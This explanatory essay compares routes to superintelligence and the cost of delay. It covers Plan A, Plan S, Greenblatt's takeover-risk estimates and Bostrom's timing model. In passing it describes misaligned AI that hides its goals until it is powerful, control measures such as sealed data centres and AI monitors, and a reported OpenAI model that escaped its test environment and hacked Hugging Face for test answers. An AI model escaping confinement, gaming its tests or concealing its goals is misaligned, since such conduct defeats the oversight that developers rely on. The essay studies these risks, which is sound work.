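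Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* changes Jones's first model in two ways. The economy now grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and a pause before switching it on can reduce the danger. The growth alone cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15 when utility is close to logarithmic, the case it affects most. With a utility curvature of 2 and Jones's original figures for growth and risk, it also means the planner should never switch the AI on unless they discount the future by more than 7% a year. This is because AI now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer without AI.

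The results on pausing are less clear. Houlden considers an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause that cuts this risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, but in most cases it lowers that value slightly because people have to wait for the benefits. Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with each year of waiting reducing the risk by about 10%. The best pause is five years in one calculation, which brings the yearly risk down to 0.6%, and thirteen years in another, which brings it down to 0.27%. In Houlden's original table, the best choice for planners with high curvature was not to pause at all, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code and said that correcting it revealed worthwhile pauses that the table had missed. He warns against taking any of these numbers too literally.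 They also depend on safety improving during the pause, which isn't guaranteed.

A safer route may also cost money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. In that example, spending a full year's output would lower the risk to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%.

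Even with such weak returns, and no value placed on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. Jones uses a curvature of 2 here as well, so the planner who would spend 15.8% of output on safety is the same one who would accept a 13% risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in wealth if that were the only offer.

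Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and was at least 1% of output in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third, it was almost always zero, because the risk was already tiny or because money could do little to reduce it.

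## What other routes are proposed, and how much safer would they be?

Jones's planner can make AI safer by spending money or taking more time, but that leaves open what a safer route consists of. The most detailed proposals focus on the stage when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Many researchers expect progress to accelerate sharply at that point, in what they call an intelligence explosion, because each generation of systems would build its successor faster than people could. Some proposals would slow it by months and others by a decade or more, and a few people would rather build a different kind of AI.

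### A delay of months

Amodei proposes the smallest change. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for leading AI companies. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company with a much stronger model would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

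Under this plan, the same companies keep building the same kind of AI, and only the US government has to act. Amodei opposes a general pause. Four of these waits would add between eight months and a year, so the benefits would arrive only slightly later. If background risk is 1% a year, a year's delay makes up for that risk if it lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%.

Ninety days may not be enough time to learn how to lower it even that far. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, doubts that a few months of extra safety work would be enough. He explained why in July, before Amodei's essay appeared, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His main reason is that some failures stay hidden. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, may be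 clever enough to realise that its goals differ from theirs and behave well until it no longer needs to. Testers could then find nothing wrong in the whole 90 days.

Kokotajlo also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training with a different design. Safer designs may be slower or need more computing power. He thinks alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, will probably take more than a year to solve. He doubts that ten years would be enough for humans working without AI help.

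### A delay of ten years

On 9 July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which describes, year by year, a world in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this strategy Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

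The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how it would. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all are in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply, and the governments can trace many of the rest through sales records. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the search would find 98.5% of them. All these chips go to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment shows each government what the other is doing.

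A government could still hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and use them to build superintelligence in secret, but the group calculates that this would take more than a decade. Some people think it would be much quicker. Kokotajlo points out that if a secret project could do it in two years with so few chips, the big companies could do it in months with the chips they have now, so the world without a deal would be even more dangerous than he believes.

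Companies would also have to publish their research as they do it, including how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. *total research transparency would be nice* calls this the plan's "beating heart", because governments would use it to find out what needs regulating. Rival companies could point out each other's dangerous experiments, and anyone could check whether a developer was training its AI to favour a particular politician. Each country would regulate its own companies and put pressure on other countries whose work looked unsafe.

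Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. Because developers don't assume these systems are trustworthy, they keep them in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the expert-level systems do. Vast numbers of the expert-level systems work on alignment, first to make themselves more reliable and then to find out how to build a superintelligence safely. If they haven't succeeded by 2040, the pause continues.

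The slowdown is itself risky because the world would keep making chips during it. If the deal collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore makes new data centres easy to destroy. Their chips might need a code sent regularly by the rival government to keep working. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory.

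In the Plan A scenario, much of the benefit of AI arrives during the ten-year delay. The economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and everyone receives a share of the new wealth. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035. If he is right, most of the benefits that Jones counted, including longer lives, would arrive before superintelligence, and the loss from delay (d in the earlier formula) would be small. The case for Plan A depends heavily on this forecast. If expert-level AI were much less productive, people would wait ten years for most of the benefits.

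80,000 Hours reports that, even with the deal in place, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He most fears that regulators will mistake a dangerous system for a safe one and approve it, most likely in the first years of the deal. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

Kokotajlo's better-known figure is 70%. Ryuta Hamamoto, a columnist for the company TIMEWELL, points out that this is Kokotajlo's probability of a huge catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and that many people who saw the headline took it for a forecast of extinction. If the 70% covers every route, including Plan A, his other two figures imply that the risk without Plan A is 73% if Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, and 84% if it has a 20% chance. This assumes that "total catastrophe" and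 AI taking control are the same event, which they may not be. If they are, his numbers imply that Plan A would make disaster about five times less likely.

### A delay of decades

Kokotajlo's group also describes a "Plan S", for "shut it all down". Companies could keep running their existing models, but governments would ban training more capable ones and researching better algorithms. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he doesn't expect a shutdown to last. A secret project would also be more dangerous if everyone else had stopped, and people would miss out on what expert-level AI could do for them. But in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, he wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A", and he told 80,000 Hours that he might switch if he became convinced that countries could keep such a deal going for decades.

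Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI do want a ban that lasts that long. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and survive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, track the chips and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe applications. The treaty has no end date because it is meant to last until development can continue without these dangers.

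One clear advantage of a halt over Plan A is that no regulator has to judge correctly whether a powerful new system is safe. Kokotajlo concedes that anyone very worried about regulators getting this wrong should choose Plan S. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's comparison of four possible futures. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, favour building an "off switch" and then halting development, a strategy they say depends on the fewest conditions.

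Yudkowsky and Soares hope to use the extra decades to make humans more intelligent, so that more capable people can attempt the alignment problem. One supporter of this idea compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible life decision while drunk. He thinks we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

Kokotajlo is much less hopeful about enhancement. He points out that many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very clever, so cleverer people might build it sooner. He also thinks that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would take at least 40 years and probably more than 60. A researcher who had once argued that gene editing could make adults much more intelligent said in the same discussion that he had been far too optimistic. He now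 expects more from editing genes before birth, which might work within a couple of decades, but the children would then have to grow up.

Whether a 40-year wait is sensible depends mostly on how dangerous you think the current route is. If background risk is 1% a year, waiting loses about a third of the value of survival. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving superintelligence built with current methods should still wait if doing so raises that chance to 15%, but someone who thinks the chance is already 90% should not, even if waiting would make AI perfectly safe. If background risk is only 0.1% a year, the second person should also wait, provided that the risk from AI falls from 10% to about 6%. These calculations don't count the people who would die of old age during the wait.

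Alexander gives another reason not to wait too long. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so training a dangerous system may eventually take no more computing power than a university has. By then the inspectors would have far too many places to search.

One commenter's solution was to dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. Governments would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and the extremely specialised machines inside them. He estimated that rebuilding all this and training leading systems again would take 10 to 20 years, so the end of the treaty wouldn't mean an immediate race. He also thought governments could control physical objects better than ideas. He imagined, for example, an Indian company making its AI slightly smarter with a technique that it only half describes in public. Academics complain, a regulator with 200 staff opens talks, and competitors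 copy the technique before anyone reaches a decision. He doubted that regulating algorithms would ever slow progress by more than half.

Kokotajlo thought this variant might be as good as Plan A or better. Under Plan A itself, he would rather let computing power grow and hold back new algorithms, because an algorithm can't be uninvented and he suspects that new designs break existing safety methods more often than larger versions of familiar ones do. Plentiful chips would also make it practical to use a safe design that needs ten times as much computing power. Tom Davidson, another researcher, would instead limit new chips and let algorithms improve, so that if the race restarted, it would have less hardware to run on. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative".

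### A different kind of AI

Besides slowing development, companies could lower the risk by building a different kind of AI. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and several colleagues proposed one called Scientist AI. Most leading companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, whereas Scientist AI would be designed only to understand the world. One part would develop theories to explain data, and the other would use them to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and developers could use it to check an agent's planned actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

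A single developer could build Scientist AI without a treaty, and Bengio has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to try. It would be less convenient than an agent, since people would have to carry out the experiments and make the decisions. The bigger problem is that someone could easily turn a very good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and connecting its answers to a computer that carries them out. Scientist AI would therefore lower the overall risk only if other developers stopped building dangerous agents, or if it worked well enough as a guard to keep those agents under control.

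Narrow AI does only one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists develop drugs, but it can't plan a cyberattack. The case for building a risky general system weakens as tools like this achieve more. In Jones's medical example, narrow AI that achieved half the reduction in deaths would lower the acceptable risk just as ordinary medicine would. But nobody knows how many of the benefits of general AI narrow systems could provide. Curing the diseases of old age may take the broad scientific ability that makes general systems both attractive and dangerous.

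Grace contrasts GPT with brain emulation, in which researchers would map a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy should start out with human feelings and values, so nobody would have to work out how to add them. The technology is a long way off. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show everything a working copy would need. Emulation could be dangerous too. Whoever controlled the emulations could make millions of copies and run them far faster than any living person thinks. Partial knowledge of how brains work might also help someone build a more alien kind of AI before the first emulation was ready.

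### Putting numbers on the routes

The clearest figures for P(doom | route) are in Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the risk of AI takeover in five situations, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. His plans are lettered similarly to those in *AI 2040*, but they aren't identical, and he published them nine months earlier.

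| Greenblatt's plan | Time gained for safety work | Chance of this situation | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong international agreement | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B: US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C: leading company uses its own lead for safety | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D: small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little | 45% | 45% |
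| E: almost no dedicated effort | None | 15% | 75% |

The overall risk is about 38% when each situation is weighted by its probability, but the worst route is more than ten times as dangerous as the best.

These numbers are one researcher's judgement, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to calculate them from. Another careful person could easily double or halve any of them.

If these estimates are roughly right, the modest step from Plan D to Plan C is the most valuable, cutting the risk by 25 percentage points. Going all the way from Plan C to an international agreement cuts it by another 13. Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate on Plans C and D, which are also the most likely, and that much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. But the table doesn't show how much a few months' delay would reduce the risk by itself. A company that gives up its lead for safety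 probably also tests its models more thoroughly and listens to its safety researchers, so the risk might fall by much less if a law forced a careless company to wait just as long.

The figures also imply how much delay each improvement could justify, if an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future. Moving from Plan D to Plan A is justified unless the delay loses more than 41% of the value of survival. The limit is 14% for moving from Plan C to Plan A, and 6.5% for moving from Plan B to Plan A. With a background risk of 1% a year, Plan A's extra seven to nine years would lose between 6.8% and 8.6%, so Plan B would be slightly better. At 0.1% a year, Plan A is clearly better. Someone who accepts every number in Greenblatt's table could therefore still reasonably prefer two years of delay to ten if they think the background risk is around 1% a year.

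Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, thinks the 13% risk estimate for Plan B is too low because it neglects competition from China. If the United States spends up to three years on safety while Chinese companies keep going, it may not have the lead that the plan assumes. Greenblatt replied briefly, mentioning sabotage of Chinese AI companies. Segerie then asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to reason like a superforecaster, and it suggested 27%, with a range of 15% to 45%. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, but Claude also raised the risks for Plans C and D, arguing that any slowdown China doesn't join has the same weakness. Greenblatt gives those two plans a combined 70% chance, so if the objection is right, the overall risk could be well above 38%.

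Kokotajlo is about twice as pessimistic as Greenblatt, both overall and about a ten-year international deal. But both men's estimates imply that such a deal would make disaster five to six times less likely than the other routes, taken together. Their agreement is only weak evidence, since they belong to the same small research community and share many assumptions. Still, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may find it easier to agree on which route is safer.

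### Does more time make AI safer?

Extra time lowers the risk only if people use it to learn something. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 exercises in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without finding out what companies were using it for. Few researchers could work with the most advanced systems, so alignment research made little progress over several years. Then a new US administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

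The exercises are better evidence about politics than about alignment, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned. But they suggest why a ten-year delay might achieve very little. A blunt limit on computing power can deprive safety researchers of the systems they need to study. Kokotajlo demands that research be published to prevent this. Publication would also give regulators time to gain experience and hear from outside critics before they approve anything dangerous.

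A few philosophers have a more basic worry, that safety work can make the eventual disaster worse. In 2024 Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne set out the argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* A climber who is certain to fall at some point will fall further if better equipment lets her climb higher first. In the same way, if AI is bound to fail eventually and a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, then safety measures that let people build more powerful systems before the failure will increase the harm.

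The argument can hold even if failure isn't inevitable. Suppose a careless AI is certain to fail early and kill a million people, after which everybody gives up on the technology. A careful route avoids that accident but leads to systems with a 7% chance of killing all eight billion of us. The careful route's expected death toll is 560 million, so it is clearly less safe than the careless one, though its benefits might still justify it.

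The weak point is the reliance on an early accident that is small enough to survive but alarming enough to make people stop. A fast route may not produce one. If Kokotajlo is right about hidden failures, a misaligned system could behave well until it was powerful enough to win. Also, once AI systems can kill everyone, making them more powerful can't raise the death toll, but making them less likely to fail still helps.

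The argument is strongest against safety measures that only make AI reliable enough for people to trust it with more power. It is much weaker against a limit on that power, such as Plan A's pause at the level of human experts, because the pause stops AI from gaining more power while people may still be able to survive a failure. People can also learn from small failures in the meantime. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. In about four of the group's exercises, an AI made a more serious escape and frightened governments into shutting down most of the world's data centres so that they could rebuild more carefully. The escaped AI was by then the most intelligent thing on the planet, but it was moving between scattered collections of laptops and had too little computing power to improve itself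 quickly. The players ran out of time before finding out who would have won.

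## What would waiting cost people alive today?

While the world waits for safer AI, people keep dying of things that AI might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), starts from this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which makes the strongest case against a long wait.

Kokotajlo likened building superintelligence, even carefully, to Russian roulette. Bostrom disagrees with the comparison because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A patient with severe heart disease may die in surgery but has only months to live without it. They might still put it off if a better surgeon is on the way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom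 replies that you could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

A commenter on Grace's post made the same point about her 200mph drive. If the journey is long enough, you'll die of old age on the way unless you drive that fast. The commenter concluded that, for most people, her argument justified slowing down only a little.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. His models cover people alive today, and he leaves future generations for later work.

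### Now or never

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, cures ageing and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that death rate forever would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life as long as

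(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 97.1%.

Bostrom told one critic that he picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". The limit hardly depends on the exact number, but it does depend on AI curing ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

In a post on an online forum, he concludes that it is "plausible" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the copy of the paper on his own website, he calls this "clear".

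The 97.1% comes from comparing building advanced AI with never building it, so it can't show whether to launch this year or in ten years. Bostrom knows this, and most of his paper is about timing.

### Now or later

In the timing model, each year of further work reduces the risk of a disastrous launch by a fixed proportion, called the safety progress rate, while people keep dying at the ordinary rate. With a safety progress rate of 10% a year, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

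Call the yearly death rate before launch m0 (1/40) and the rate after a successful launch m1 (1/1,400). The model treats safety progress as continuous, so a yearly rate g becomes λ = −ln(1 − g), which is about 0.105 when g is 10%. For someone facing a launch risk of p, each extra year of waiting has three effects:

- They gain a year of ordinary life.
- The launch becomes safer by λp, which is worth λp × 1,400 years.
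- They have a chance m0 of dying first, which would cost them the (1 − p) × 1,400 years they could have expected from a launch.

Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

1 + λp/m1 = m0(1 − p)/m1.

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(λ + m0).

People should wait until the risk falls to p*, or launch at once if it is already lower. If the risk starts at a higher level, p0, the best wait is ln(p0/p*)/λ years, which is equivalent to the formula in the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

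| Safety progress per year | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

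(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who recreated it found the mistake.)

The old limit of 97.1% applies only in the top row, where waiting doesn't improve safety. If safety improves by 10% a year, the highest risk worth taking without a delay drops to 18.6%, and at 50% a year it drops to 3.4%. If the risk today is 50% and safety improves by 10% a year, people alive now can expect 40 more years if nobody ever launches superintelligence, 700 if someone launches it today, and about 910 if they wait 9.4 years. Launching today is far better for them than never launching, but it gives each person about 210 fewer expected years than waiting. So Grace's point holds even in the paper that makes the best case for speed.

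Most of the best waits are short, though. Safety work is soon finished if safety improves quickly, and people die before they see much benefit if it improves very slowly. Waiting several decades is best only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

In the model, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. That gives people about 1,121 expected years of life, but the risk at launch is still 18.6%. Someone who wants a lower risk gives up little by waiting longer. A five-year wait gives people 1,094 expected years and brings the risk under 12%.

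### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. These are the best waits when safety improves by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | From 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
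| The same, and people are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 3% discount, life ten times as good, no risk aversion | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the extra centuries lie mostly in the distant future and so count for less. A better life after launch shortens the wait because people lose more by postponing it. This effect is limited, because the better that life would be, the more it matters to survive to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, launching at once is never right if the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good.

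Risk aversion lengthens the wait further. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. Bostrom represents this by raising the total value of a person's remaining life to the power 0.74, a figure in the middle of health economists' estimates. This correction is mild, since someone with those preferences would still accept a 40% risk of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. With it, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 21%, if it started at 50% or more.

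### Who gains from speed

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the basic model with 10% safety progress, someone who expects to live another eight years should accept a launch risk of up to 54%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. If the risk today were 30%, the first person would want to launch now and the second to wait about eight years. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose, so Bostrom expects them to prefer an earlier date than comfortable people.

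Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is worse off. They would give extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, and so would generally choose an earlier launch. This applies to poor countries despite their younger populations, since Bostrom finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Bostrom accepts that the best wait would be significantly longer if 80-year-olds, having already had a full life, had a weaker claim to more years than the young. He rejects this "full cup" view, as he calls it, because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Even in poor health, old people value their time highly. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

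The model also assumes that everyone gets the long life. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. The average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, which would justify almost no risk. But access would have to be extremely narrow to have this effect. If 3% of people got 1,400 years and everyone else got 40, the average would double, and the now-or-never limit would still be about 50%. That limit partly reflects the use of an average, since 97% of people would be accepting a 50% risk of death for no extra years of life.

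### Fast, then slow

In the model so far, safety improves at a constant rate and people can launch superintelligence whenever they like. Bostrom drops both assumptions in his later models. Until superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He expects rapid progress at that point, which slows as they solve the easier problems.

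In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% after 1.3 years. Over the next five years it falls only to about 8%, so the best pause is 1.3 years. The best pause is also 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, but 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

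If a year of safety work is worth most just after the system exists, it makes sense to build the system quickly. In one version of Bostrom's analysis, the system is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. A planner who could skip those five years should do so, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

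The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is, but gets a test result each time the risk has fallen by a fifth. With the same rates of progress as before, the planner pauses for an average of 1.4 years if the system started with a 1% risk and 8.9 years if it started at 99%. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

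One commenter called this the "Tokyo Drift strategy": accelerate towards the edge of a cliff, then pull the handbrake at the last possible second. In the model, the planner can always stop in time, so rushing loses only the safety work that the skipped years would have allowed. Developers who have just raced each other to the same point may find it much harder to stop. The burst of progress during the pause is also an assumption, and it depends on tests showing what is wrong with the system. If Kokotajlo is right that a misaligned AI could behave well until it no longer needs to, the months expected to be most productive might produce false confidence instead.

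### How many people would die during the wait?

Bostrom's timing model greatly overstates deaths in the first years of a delay. It sets everyone's risk of dying at 2.5% a year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. In a population of 8.2 billion, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. The model's figure is too high because it keeps the risk constant, while most people alive today will die several decades from now, when they are old.

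This makes a big difference to short delays. What people lose by waiting another year depends on how many of them die in that year, so the actual death rate should replace m0 in the formula. With 10% safety progress, the risk at which it is best to launch then drops from 18.6% to 6%. Starting from 20%, reaching that level would take about eleven years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table. The best wait is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years long. In the extreme case, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has as low a chance of dying this year as Bostrom expects people to have with superintelligence, so if they care only about how long they will live, they lose nothing by waiting another year.

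The post *Guys I might be an e/acc* assumes 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause in AI development and a 10% risk of doom without the pause. On those figures, the pause would result in 600 million deaths, or about 7% of everyone alive. To make up for those deaths, it would have to reduce the risk from 10% to about 3%.

The same correction changes which of Greenblatt's plans is better for people alive today. Going from a leading company's few months of caution (his Plan C) to a ten-year international agreement (his Plan A) is justified unless the delay loses more than 14% of the value of survival. At Bostrom's death rate, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the roughly nine extra years, so the agreement wouldn't be worth it for them. At the actual rate, about 7% would die, and the agreement would be worth it even counting only people now alive.

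### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for speed also weakens if ordinary medicine improves. In the basic model, if the death rate before launch is halved, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 10% rather than 18.6%, which lengthens the best wait from eight months to more than six years. Bostrom also supposes that people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with a smaller chance of dying first than they now face over ten years.

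He also tries the extreme case, in which the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old once developers have the system, before they launch it. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years at a 50% risk, it becomes 6.3 years with a 3% discount rate, or 14.9 years with a 1.5% rate.

A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom works through eight scenarios for the rate of safety progress, but treats this possibility only as a side case. The omission matters because the short waits recommended in his main tables depend partly on the assumption that no life-extending treatment will arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible. He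 apologised for having no numbers.

Some people would spend the money on medicine instead of AI. In another online discussion, a critic of AI development compared the roughly $200 billion a year that the industry was spending on research with the less than $10 billion spent on longevity, and asked whether $200 billion spent directly on longevity would achieve less. Another participant, himself very worried about AI, thought it would achieve less, because "humanity just isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand". Others suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

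Medicine can also progress during a delay, as it does in the Plan A scenario. Another participant in the same discussion accepted, for the sake of argument, that only people alive today count. He still thought a delay of about ten years probably made sense, especially if controlled AI systems could reduce deaths in the meantime. He didn't think so about the much longer pause that MIRI wants.

### Is a 97% chance that everyone dies like killing 97% of people?

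In a footnote, Bostrom says that P(doom) in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One commenter concluded from this that the now-or-never model, like Jones's, treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about what comes after them, the first is worse, because in the second the survivors could have children and rebuild.

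Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that average life expectancy would be higher at risks of up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

As the commenter pointed out, this deals with the 97% figure but not with the underlying objection. If the risk starts at 50% and safety improves by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. Under the same model, a launch certain to kill 32% of people would be equally acceptable. The distinction between killing people and letting them die doesn't help Bostrom much either. If killing is worse, then deaths caused by launching a dangerous AI should count for more than deaths from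 old age while the world waits, and the best wait gets longer.

Supporters of fast AI development dispute where the line falls between causing harm and failing to provide a benefit. One of them argued that a pause would do "grave harm" to billions of people by holding back cures. Someone replied that a delayed cure is a lost benefit rather than a harm, since a person with cancer can blame the factory that released the carcinogen but not the agency that turned down a research grant. The supporter answered that a government that forbids companies to develop the cure is more like a man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head.

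Death may not be the worst outcome. One commenter worried that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a possibility the models leave out. If such a life were as bad as the long life is good, each percentage point of risk of servitude would cancel out a percentage point of the chance of success.

### What if every generation took the gamble?

About 1% of people die each year, so someone who cares only about people alive today might slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. A critic of this rule pointed out that if humanity kept accepting a 1% risk of extinction every year to develop AI faster, it would probably be extinct within a century. The chance of surviving 100 such years is about 37%.

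The reply was that nobody would have to keep gambling, because once AI has cured ageing, there may be no other technology that offers existing people much longer lives while putting everyone at risk. This is a good answer for a single launch, which is all that Bostrom models, but it is less comforting if you apply the rule to the past. Suppose an alchemist in 1400 had found an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. The expected gain would have been 70 years each, more than people then had left, so by the now-or-never test they should have drunk it, even though nobody alive today would then exist.

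Another commenter argued that following the model would mean never launching advanced AI. If the recommended wait is three years today, it will still be three years next year, because the average person will still have 40 years left. This is mistaken, because the risk falls in the meantime, so the recommended wait shrinks to nothing. Bostrom does worry about endless postponement, but because the people in charge may always be healthy and not very old, and each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

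### What people want besides a longer life

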